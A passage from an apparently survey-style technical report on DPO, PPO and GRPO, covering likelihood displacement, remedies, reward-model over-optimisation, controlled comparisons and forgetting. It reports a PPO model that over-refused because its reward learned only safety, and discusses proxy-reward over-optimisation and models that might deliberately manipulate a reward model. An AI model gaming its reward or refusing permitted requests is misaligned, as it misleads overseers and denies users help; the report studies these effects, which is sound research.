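*From r to Q* (2024), a later paper by Rafailov and others, connects the fall to the SFT stage and treats it as something to expect. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises the argument, which relies on the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. Developers often run SFT on the preferred answers before DPO. If this works perfectly, the reference model gives answers exactly as often as they occur among the preferred ones. The average change in the preferred answers' log-probability is then

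average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over answers from π_ref = −KL(π_ref ‖ π).

The average log-ratio over the reference's answers cannot be positive, so any change from the reference policy lowers it. It falls even for the ideal policy. In the three-answer example from the start of the report, the optimum at β = 1 raises the probability of the best answer from 0.50 to 0.73, yet the average log-ratio is −0.12.

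The argument explains a modest fall in the probability of preferred answers after SFT on them. *From r to Q* reports that longer SFT makes the fall larger, as do Ren and Sutherland. But the argument gives only the direction of the change, with no limit on its size. It also doesn't imply that a fall is inevitable, because the reference never matches the preferred answers perfectly. In the experiments with CHES scores, the probability of preferred answers rose when the pairs were dissimilar enough. The argument also doesn't explain why the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, since the ideal policy would have kept it near 0.99.

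Whether a fall in a preferred answer's probability does harm depends on which answers gain. A long answer has many equivalent wordings, and it does not matter if one polite refusal replaces another. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved instruction following, which suggests that displacement is frequently benign. The training loss and the preferred answers' log-probabilities look the same whether displacement is harmful or benign, so developers have to sample answers and read or score them. A judge can easily classify refusals, but for open-ended requests it is much harder to decide whether the answers that gained are worse.

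### Remedies and their costs

Several remedies change the loss to penalize a fall in the preferred answer's probability. The most direct adds the SFT loss on the preferred answer, −log π(y_w | x), multiplied by a weight.

Pal and colleagues (2024) introduced DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty only when the preferred answer's probability falls below its probability under the reference model. It subtracts λ · max(0, log(π_ref(y_w | x) / π(y_w | x))) from the log-probability gap before multiplying by β. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) multiply the rejected answer's implicit reward by a number f slightly below 1, so that lowering that answer's probability reduces the loss by less. The table shows these losses for the two changes from the beginning of this section, at β = 0.1.

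| Loss | Preferred halved, rejected cut to a twentieth | Preferred ten times as probable, rejected unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| DPO with a likelihood term, weight 0.1 | 0.654 | 0.354 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 0.753 | 0.585 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 0.591 | 0.585 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.5 | 0.654 | 0.585 |

The row for the likelihood term includes only the change in that term since the start of training. All three methods now give the second change a lower loss than the first. DPO-Positive discourages the first change by giving it a higher loss than the 0.693 at the start of training, while DPO-Shift with f = 0.95 gives the two changes nearly the same loss.

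A likelihood term keeps rewarding the model for imitating the preferred answer even after that answer's probability has risen. This is a disadvantage when the preferred answer is good only compared with the rejected one, as in Olmo 3's DPO stage. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding the term prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering the data raised refusals more.

DPO-Shift has a different drawback, as Yang and colleagues show: lowering f keeps the preferred answers more probable but makes the model worse at ranking the pairs. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B on UltraFeedback. At f = 0.95, the perplexity of the preferred answers in the test data was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of a typical token's probability, so a typical token in these answers was about a quarter as probable after DPO as after DPO-Shift.

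This large difference hardly affected the quality of the models' own answers. On MT-Bench, Llama scored 6.44 with DPO-Shift at f = 0.95 and 6.51 with DPO, while Qwen scored 6.88 with both. Of the 16 ways of setting f, seven beat DPO for Llama and three did for Qwen, so the best scores, 6.74 and 7.04, may be partly due to the number of attempts. DPO-Shift did better in a separate comparison, but there the judge also rewarded similarity to the dataset's reference answer. Preventing displacement on ordinary chat data seems to bring a small benefit at most, which fits the view that displacement is often harmless there.

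The method is also sensitive to mistakes in choosing f. With f = 1.05, which rewards lowering the rejected answer's probability slightly more than DPO does, Llama soon produced unreadable text.

Filtering removes the pairs that cause displacement without changing the loss. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more. Discarding at least 85% of the data is acceptable when a model can easily generate more pairs, but expensive when people have labelled them. An alternative is to collect pairs whose answers differ more. DPO on SORRY-Bench's own answers, which came from many different models and had human labels, caused no displacement even without filtering.

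Ren and Sutherland propose running SFT on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO. The rejected answers are then no longer improbable, which weakens the squeezing effect. The table shows how often two judge models preferred a model trained this way to one that had ordinary SFT before the same DPO training.

| Passes of DPO | Wins according to ChatGPT, % | Wins according to Claude, % |
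|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 47 |
| 2 | 65 | 52 |
| 4 | 69 | 60 |
| 6 | 67 | 54 |

The new model was slightly worse before DPO because it had learned to imitate the rejected answers, but it was better after DPO. The method suits data in which both answers are reasonable. It would be risky if the rejected answers were dangerous, since the model would first learn to give them.

Sampling pairs from the current model also yields more probable rejected answers. Kim and colleagues recommend repeating this sampling during training, partly because a fixed dataset gives no direct signal about answers it lacks. But the pairs in the refusal experiment also came from the models being trained. Sampling from the model weakens the squeezing effect but doesn't make the two answers in a pair less alike. If anything, a model that nearly always refuses will produce more pairs of similar refusals.

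### Displacement in on-policy training

GRPO also lowers the probability of bad answers, but it samples them from the current model and judges whether each one is correct. Deng, Ren and colleagues tested whether this prevents displacement in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025). They used three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, sampled eight answers to each maths question and kept the questions that had both correct and incorrect answers. For each question, they started from the original model, made one GRPO update and measured the change in the average log-probability of the correct answers.

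For some questions, the probability of correct answers barely rose or even fell. Falls were common in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, while the more typical problem in the other two models was a small rise. When the researchers removed the updates from incorrect answers, the probability of correct answers often rose several times as much, so those updates were the main cause.

The incorrect answers to the affected questions were often nearly right. In one example, the model was asked to count the odd primes below 30. It reasoned well and listed the primes correctly, but left 29 out of the final list and answered 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises every part of an incorrect answer equally, including the steps it shares with correct answers. DPO has a similar effect when the preferred and rejected answers are alike.

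Removing negative updates altogether, so that the model learned only from correct answers, lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model's average on five maths tests from 41.1% with GRPO to 39.8%. Deng and colleagues instead stopped penalising only those tokens in an incorrect answer whose internal states most resembled those of tokens in correct answers. This raised the Qwen model's average to 41.9%, and a 3-billion-parameter model's from 33.9% to 36.3%.

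These gains depend on very few problems. One of the five tests has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, and one extra correct answer there accounts for most of the Qwen maths model's improvement. The 3-billion-parameter model's gain comes mainly from a 12.5-point rise on one test, and it did worse on two others. The evidence that displacement occurs in GRPO is therefore stronger than the evidence that preventing it improves results.

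Displacement is probably less dangerous in GRPO because new samples can reveal it. If correct answers become rarer, the next batch contains fewer of them, and each receives a larger advantage. In a group of eight, each correct answer has an advantage of 1 if four are correct, but 2.6 if only one is. In DPO, the weight on a pair shrinks as the gap between the answers grows, even when both are becoming less probable. GRPO's correction works only while the model produces some correct answers, since a group with none has no effect on training.

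The correction may also fail in longer tasks. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use search tools over many steps. It finds that penalizing wrong actions harms correct ones most when the wrong actions are improbable or have internal states similar to those of the correct ones. Ren and Sutherland, and Razin and colleagues, identified the same conditions for DPO. Neither GRPO paper's theory covers PPO, where an accurate value model could greatly reduce the penalty on correct steps in a wrong answer.

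## What measured comparisons of PPO and DPO show

A fair comparison of PPO and DPO has to account for drift, because the quality of a model's answers tends to rise and then fall as training moves the model away from its reference model. The fall is called over-optimisation, where the reward used in training keeps rising while the true quality of the answers declines. A method may therefore do better in a comparison because its update is better, or only because its training stopped closer to peak quality.

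### How quality changes with drift under PPO

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges would take many thousands of judgements at every stage of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter network from the InstructGPT project, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, 90,000 of which were used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. PPO then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy on a proxy's scores, while the gold model tracked how good the answers really were.

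As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell. It followed the curve

gold score = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref),

with constants a and b that depend on the proxy reward model. The square root makes d behave more like an ordinary distance. The scale is set so that the starting model scores zero.

The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = exp(a/b), which is e times as far. The policy has therefore lost its entire gain once the KL divergence reaches e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. The table shows the curve for the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.4.

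| KL from the starting model, in nats | 1 | 4 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.79 | 1.54 | 0.79 | about 0 |

Gao and colleagues found that the formula fitted better than the alternatives they tried, although it cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Larger proxy models had a smaller b and almost the same a, so the peak was higher and came later. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the smaller one because it started out better, but it peaked at almost the same divergence.

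More preference data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than guessing. Making four passes over the same comparisons was no better than making one, but a single pass over four times as many comparisons did much better. Gao and colleagues found no equally clean formula for the effect of data. The theoretical paper *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) addresses this gap by treating the amount of preference data and the permitted divergence as separate budgets.

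Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, it raised the proxy score at a given divergence from the starting policy but did not measurably improve the gold score, so its effect was similar to stopping the run early. They warn that this result could be sensitive to PPO's settings, and they tested it with only one size of policy and reward model.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also warns against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimised a policy. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and a reward model picks the best one. This gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so even choosing from 60,000 answers moves the output distribution only 10 nats. PPO had a far larger KL divergence for the same improvement. Some changes to a policy add to the divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, well-aimed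 change can affect behaviour a great deal. Comparing PPO and DPO at equal KL divergence is therefore a useful check, but it doesn't guarantee that both have been optimised equally hard.

The gold model stands in for human judgement, so the experiment does not capture any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues add that the curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

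### The same rise and fall under DPO

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO can over-optimise, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit and generates no answers during training. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a version of SLiC, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 other posts with the summaries in the dataset.

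A smaller β led to a larger divergence, as the theory predicts. With all three losses, the win rate rose with the divergence up to a point and then fell. The PPO curve, with win rates in place of gold scores, fitted these results with half the error of a parabola in KL. But a parabola in √KL, the shape Gao and colleagues had found for best-of-n sampling, fitted about as well. So the results confirm the rise and fall but don't establish which formula describes it.

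In the runs that β constrained least, the win rate was highest after a quarter of a pass through the data, then declined while the divergence kept growing. With batches of 128 pairs, a quarter of a pass is only about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still rising to its full value for the first 150. The researchers tested only a few checkpoints per run, so the true peak may have come earlier or later. Each win rate was measured on 256 posts and has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the evidence for a decline comes from the pattern across many runs rather than any single run.

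At the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further than the larger ones, reached a lower win rate and began to decline almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model declined less, and it hardly declined with IPO, which supports the argument for IPO's bounded target. IPO also drifted less than DPO at the same β, but that is weaker evidence because β does not mean quite the same thing in the two losses.

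Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking pairs was useful for predicting the win rate or its decline. Penalising longer answers changed the trade-off between drift and quality but did not prevent over-optimisation, so length cannot be the whole explanation. Rafailov and colleagues also found that as the log-probability of the preferred answers fell, the win rate rose at first, then dropped once the fall became large. This fits the view that moderate likelihood displacement is often harmless.

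This experiment included no PPO runs, so it cannot show which method gives better answers at a given divergence. DPO did better than PPO in the original DPO paper's film-review test, but PPO clearly fell short of the optimum there.

### The dialogue contest and the 42–28–30 split

Xu and colleagues make the broadest claim for PPO, that it beat DPO in all their experiments. For dialogue, they trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They scored the results with a reward model not used in training and had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with those of the SFT model. Their tests included iterative DPO, which trains on newly generated answers in each round.

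| Method | Score from the separate reward model | Wins over the SFT model, % | Losses to the SFT model, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | | |
| DPO | 0.611 | 53 | 16 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 54 | 13 |
| PPO | 0.718 | 58 | 13 |

When GPT-4 compared PPO and DPO directly, PPO won 42% of the comparisons, DPO won 30% and 28% were ties. Zeng and colleagues reprint these figures in their 2026 overview as evidence that DPO can do worse than RLHF in practice.

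GPT-4 compared PPO and DPO answers to only 100 prompts. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers counted inconsistent verdicts as ties. PPO won 42 of the 72 decided comparisons and DPO won 30. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in five. Human raters also leaned towards PPO, which won 45% of their comparisons, tied 26% and lost 29%. They agreed with GPT-4 60% of the time, compared with about 35% expected by chance. PPO was probably better here, but the margin is uncertain.

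The overview leaves out the next row of the original table, in which PPO beat iterative DPO by only 36% to 28%, with 36% ties. Human raters preferred PPO by 38% to 33%. Zeng and colleagues mention online DPO as a possible remedy but conclude that reinforcement learning appears necessary for a language model to reach its full potential. The omitted row gives little support to that conclusion for dialogue.

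The comparison was also unequal. Xu and colleagues did not match the methods by drift or report how much each model drifted. PPO trained for five passes, compared with two for DPO, and also had to generate its answers. For DPO, the researchers tried several batch sizes but only one learning rate. In a separate test, varying β between 0.05 and 0.2 made little difference to DPO's results.

They also kept the PPO checkpoint with the highest validation score but describe no such selection for DPO. If DPO can peak within the first quarter of a pass through the data, as it did in the summarisation runs, a two-pass run without this selection might end long after its best checkpoint.

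### DPO's sensitivity to its data

The dataset for the safety experiment, SafeRLHF, has separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues marked the more helpful answer as preferred when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They started with a model trained on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, so the model's answers differed from those in the preference pairs. The table gives helpfulness relative to a model released by the dataset's creators.

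| Training | Safe answers, % | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca only | 41.6 | −2.62 |
| DPO from that model | 55.4 | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on the dataset's safe answers | 71.8 | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8 | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8 | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9 | −2.96 |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | 99.5 | 1.69 |
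| PPO after further SFT on the safe answers | 99.6 | 4.47 |

DPO performed much better when the starting model had already learned to write answers like those in the dataset. Removing pairs whose answers were both safe or both unsafe also increased safety. This resembles Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, where pairs of two refusals caused the harm. PPO produced safe answers almost every time without either change.

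The gap in helpfulness depends partly on which DPO model is compared with PPO. Xu and colleagues' main results use the DPO model trained on the most heavily filtered data. The DPO model whose training data kept the pairs of safe answers was more helpful than the PPO model trained from Alpaca, but nearly a fifth of its answers were unsafe. None of their DPO models was both as safe and as helpful as PPO.

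In these tests, PPO suffered less than DPO from unfamiliar answers but more from a reward that left something out. When the researchers removed both kinds of pair, PPO's helpfulness fell to −8.04, far below DPO's −2.86 on the same filtered data. They suggest that the reward model had learned only about safety, so refusing was always a good option and the policy often declined to answer.

### Code, and the details that made PPO work

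Programming tasks allow a more objective comparison, because a program either passes its tests or fails. Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama models on APPS, a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. For PPO, the reward was 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. For iterative DPO, the model wrote five programs per problem and the tests determined which were correct.

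The researchers also added three improvements to plain PPO, one after another. The table shows how many problems the 34-billion-parameter model solved within five attempts.

| Method | Introductory, % | Interview, % | Competition, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| Plain PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| With advantage normalisation | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
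| With larger batches as well | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| With a slowly updated reference as well | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, as GRPO does within each group. Larger batches help when success is rare. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, about half of all batches of 64 attempts contain no correct program, compared with fewer than 1% of batches of 512. The last improvement gradually updates the reference model toward the policy, which lets the policy move further from the SFT model.

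On code, PPO without these improvements did far worse than the SFT model and iterative DPO, but with all three it beat both at every level. Implementation details therefore mattered more on code than the choice between PPO and DPO. On dialogue, the same three improvements raised PPO's score only from 0.706 to 0.718, and even plain PPO scored higher than iterative DPO. Model size also mattered on code, where PPO with all three improvements solved slightly fewer problems than the SFT model at 7 billion parameters.

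On CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems, each model generated 1,000 programs per problem, and up to ten that passed the public tests were submitted. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the problems, PPO 22.4%, iterative DPO 3.2% and ordinary DPO none. The ordinary DPO model often generated meaningless fragments of code.

A score of zero suggests that the run failed, so it is weak evidence of how DPO performs when training succeeds. Displacement is a plausible cause, because the pairs consisted of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, which the model itself might rarely have written and which probably shared much of their text. Starting from an unsuitable model had a similar effect on APPS. DPO solved 0.24% of the problems when it started from a 13-billion-parameter model that had not gone through SFT, compared with 12.8% when it started from the SFT model. PPO solved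 13.8% and 15.1%, respectively.

The code experiments, like the dialogue ones, did not compare the methods on equal terms. PPO trained for 16 passes, while the researchers stopped DPO after one because it had already made the model worse. They did not match the two methods' drift, and PPO received much more tuning through the three improvements. Iterative DPO benefited from labels based on the same tests as PPO's rewards, but when all five of the model's programs failed, the preferred answer was a correct solution from the dataset. Its training data for the hardest problems were therefore partly offline.

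### The size of the algorithm's effect

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* gives a better idea of how much the algorithm matters compared with the data. The researchers trained TÜLU 2 13B, an open chat model based on Llama 2, with both methods on each of five preference datasets. For each dataset, DPO used the same pairs as PPO's reward model, and PPO took its prompts from that dataset. Eleven tests measured factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

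| Preference data | Average, DPO | Average, PPO | Coding, DPO | Coding, PPO | Safety, DPO | Safety, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 42.4 | 46.4 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 45.9 | 46.4 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 44.2 | 45.9 | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 45.9 | 47.7 | 91.9 | 91.8 |

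PPO had the higher average on all five datasets, but its mean lead was only 0.7 points. Moving from the worst dataset to the best raised the average by 6.3 points with either method, about nine times PPO's lead. DPO's averages on a wider selection of 14 datasets ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

PPO's reported lead of 2.3 points in safety comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers seem to have often preferred more toxic answers. Without that dataset, DPO was slightly ahead. PPO's lead in coding is more consistent. It did better on all five datasets and never scored below the SFT model's 45.1, while DPO fell below that score on three. DPO was 2.5 points ahead in truthfulness, mostly because of an eight-point lead on Nectar.

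PPO also led by 1.3 points in reasoning, possibly because PPO-trained models were much more likely to write out their reasoning on maths and logic problems, even without examples of this in the prompt.

A better reward model widened PPO's overall lead only slightly. A 70-billion-parameter reward model scored 73.6 on a benchmark for reward models, compared with 61.0 for the 13-billion-parameter model it replaced. With the larger model, the policy's score on school maths rose from 53 to 58, but its average over all the tests rose only from 62.2 to 62.8.

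This comparison is more controlled than that of Xu and colleagues because both methods used the same data and starting model. It did not equalise compute, because PPO also needed a reward model, a value model and newly generated answers, and it did not match the two methods by KL. The researchers report that tuning β was important for PPO, and the 0.7-point lead is small enough that differences in tuning could explain it.

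### Fresh answers or a different update

PPO differs from DPO in how it updates the policy and in where its training answers come from. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, isolated the second difference by using the IPO loss for both offline and online training. The offline version learned from a fixed set of pairs. The online version sampled new pairs from the current policy, and a preference model chose the better answer in each. That preference model had learned from the same fixed pairs, so the online version used no extra human judgements.

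The experiments compared the two versions on summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat data. As in the work of Gao and colleagues, a separate gold model judged the answers. Quality rose and then fell as KL divergence increased in both versions, but the online version generally did better at the same divergence and had a higher peak on all four tasks. Its lead was larger on summarisation and helpfulness than on the other two.

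This comparison, unlike those between PPO and DPO, was made at equal drift. Tang and colleagues also combined the offline results from many settings but used a single, lightly tuned setting online, so the tuning favoured the offline method, which still did worse. They did not equalise compute, and online training needs more of it for sampling and the preference model. The experiment tested neither PPO nor DPO, which is its main limitation for choosing between them. The researchers expect the findings to carry over to DPO because related losses behave similarly, but the experiment does not measure the effect of PPO's clipping or value model.

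They then looked for reasons for the gap. Neither the wider coverage of the online data nor the poor quality of some offline answers explained it convincingly. Using larger policies or a loss that does not compare pairs did not remove it. Generating the offline pairs from a model close to the initial policy, which imitates the first stage of an online run, did help.

Offline training also made policies better at picking the preferable of two existing answers, but they wrote worse answers than policies trained online. Rafailov and colleagues likewise found that ranking accuracy was only weakly related to the quality of a DPO model's own answers. Training on a fixed dataset teaches a model to separate the answers in that dataset, and affects what the model writes only indirectly. Online training applies the same loss to answers the model is currently likely to give.

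Iterative DPO also tests whether fresh answers explain PPO's advantage. In the dialogue experiment, it closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO, as scored by the separate reward model. In the safety experiment, it matched PPO's safety but was much less helpful. On code, it made the model worse at every size. Fresh answers therefore seem to explain much of PPO's advantage in dialogue but not in programming, where iterative DPO also relied on some solutions from the dataset.

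Sampling fresh answers does not prevent over-optimisation if the model that judges them stays the same. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model on new comparisons during a run. For a total distance d split into k equal rounds, the formula predicts that the gold score rises by b · d · log k. In the invented example above, four rounds would add about 2.5 points at 20 nats, more than doubling the score. This is a prediction rather than a measurement, and it assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in each round sum to d. Ziegler and colleagues' experiments with fresh comparisons gave mixed results.

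### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly addresses these results indirectly. The 2026 overview by Zeng and colleagues repeats the 2024 dialogue result without retesting it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* also cites the rise and fall under PPO and DPO as established findings and develops a theory around them.

He and colleagues (2026) found that their method DAR, which applies a different loss to newly sampled answers, beat PPO. This fits the view that using newly sampled answers matters more than PPO's particular update. The experiment compared PPO with another on-policy method, so it cannot confirm or overturn PPO's lead over DPO.

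Ministral 3's online DPO and Olmo 3's reinforcement learning after offline DPO suggest a similar conclusion, but neither recipe replicates the 2024 comparisons. A replication would require training models with PPO and DPO on the same data, choosing the best checkpoint for each method and comparing them at several levels of drift.

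## Which method forgets earlier abilities

OpenAI's researchers noticed forgetting in PPO before DPO existed. In 2022, the PPO stage made their InstructGPT models better than GPT-3 at following requests but worse at several standard language tasks, including reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing a sensible ending for a passage (HellaSwag) and translating French into English. They called this loss an alignment tax.

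### The alignment tax and its remedies

To reduce the tax, OpenAI mixed gradients from GPT-3's original training data into the PPO stage. The combined objective is

PPO's objective + c · average of log π(x) over pretraining text x,

where c is a fixed weight. The policy learns from rewards and practises predicting ordinary text at the same time. This reduced the losses on all these tasks. The resulting model even beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, though it stayed behind on SQuAD, DROP and translation.

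Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well than mixing pretraining text into the training. Even with β at 100 times its usual value, scores on SQuAD and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward fell. This is probably because the penalty compares the trained model with its starting version only on answers to the training prompts, few of which may involve translation or reading tests. Pretraining text covers far more of what GPT-3 had learned.

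Yong Lin and colleagues compared remedies for the tax in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2024). They worked mainly with rejection sampling fine-tuning, which trains a model on the best of several answers it has sampled, and also tested PPO and DPO. Of these remedies, averaging the model's parameters from before and after preference training gave the best balance between reward and retained ability. But Harmon and colleagues found in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2026) that merging models this way did not reliably reduce forgetting.

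### Reinforcement learning against SFT

Most experiments on forgetting since 2025 compare SFT with GRPO and don't test DPO or PPO with a value model. GRPO, like PPO, trains on answers the model generates during training, and SFT, like DPO, uses a fixed dataset, but any conclusion about PPO and DPO from these experiments is an inference.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on maths problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. During GRPO training, the model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty. They measured forgetting with six unrelated tests of common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

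A method can forget little because it has learned little, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best retention each method achieved at each level of accuracy on the new task. With GRPO, old abilities stayed almost unchanged as accuracy on the new task rose. SFT reached similar accuracy only by losing old abilities, and on maths even small gains came with a sharp loss. On the chemistry questions, SFT showed the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

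The answers used for SFT came from other models, DeepSeek R1 for maths and GPT-4o for chemistry. The small model therefore had to learn another model's way of writing as well as the task during SFT, while it could keep its own style under GRPO.

In *Retaining by Doing* (2026, first released in October 2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks: following exact instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle that combines given numbers to reach a target. They measured the average loss across the other two tasks plus a maths test and two safety tests. The table shows changes for the two larger models in percentage points. A negative loss is a slight improvement. REINFORCE is a simpler on-policy method that uses the reward directly instead of GRPO's advantage.

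| Model and new task | SFT gain | Loss elsewhere | REINFORCE gain | Loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
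| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 6.4 | −0.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 11.9 | −0.1 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT also learned more than GRPO on IFEval, which may explain part of why it forgot more. But this can't explain the Countdown results, where GRPO gained more than twice as much as SFT with no loss of earlier abilities. Lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting under SFT, but the model then didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes over the data.

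Some of the loss may be a change in behavior rather than a loss of knowledge. The Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary conversation, fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT on Countdown, but was 42.0% after GRPO. A model that has learned to treat every request as a number puzzle would score zero even if it retained the knowledge needed to answer. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a little retraining can restore abilities that seem lost.

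### Whether drift predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues propose an "empirical forgetting law" in which the forward KL divergence between the original and trained models, KL(π_ref ‖ π), measured on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets, whichever algorithm trained it. Such a law would let developers watch for forgetting during training by monitoring the divergence, without knowing which old abilities to test.

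The closest examination of the law used a toy task. A small network was shown a handwritten digit and had to name any even digit if the one shown was even, or any odd digit if it was odd, so many different policies can be perfectly accurate. The network had first learned both this task and how to classify pictures of clothing. The researchers then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing.

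In these results, a curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). SFT and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve. For the language models, R² was 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in the estimates of divergence and accuracy, but the experiment does not rule out other causes.

In the toy task, the reverse divergence predicted forgetting almost as well as the forward one, with an R² of 0.93. Measures of how far the network's parameters had moved predicted it much less well, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58. A model can change many parameters without changing its answers much, and a small change to the wrong parameters can do a lot of damage.

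If drift determines forgetting, SFT should forget little when its training labels require little drift. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with an "oracle" that supplies labels from the perfectly accurate policy nearest to the original network. Suppose the original network, given a picture of a 4, assigns each even digit a probability of 0.18 and each odd digit 0.02. The nearest perfect policy assigns each even digit 0.2, and its divergence from the original, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is 0.11 nats. One of the ordinary SFT datasets labelled every picture of an even digit "0", which requires a divergence of 1.71 nats in this example.

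SFT on the oracle's labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on labels from a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's balance of learning and forgetting. In this task, the answers a model learned to give affected forgetting more than the algorithm did. The researchers could calculate the oracle only because there were ten possible answers. For a language model, the nearest perfect policy depends on every correct answer the model could write.

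Chen and colleagues found a weaker relation between the divergence and the loss of other abilities. Across 18 results, from two small models, three tasks and three methods, the correlation was 0.52, so a straight line accounted for about 27% of the variation (R² = 0.27). The curve that Shenfeld and colleagues fitted to their language models accounted for 71%.

Divergences on different tasks are hard to compare. SFT lowered the one-billion-parameter Llama model's other scores by 24 to 29 points whichever of the three tasks it was trained on, although the divergence was 48 nats after MMLU and 1,255 after Countdown. Using the logarithm of the divergence raises the correlation across the 18 results only to about 0.62. On every task, GRPO had the smallest divergence and the smallest drop in other scores, so divergence separates GRPO from SFT but is much less useful for ranking SFT runs.

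A possible reason is that everyone measured the drift in the wrong place. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove that a model's loss of average reward on an old task is at most

B · √(H · D / 2),

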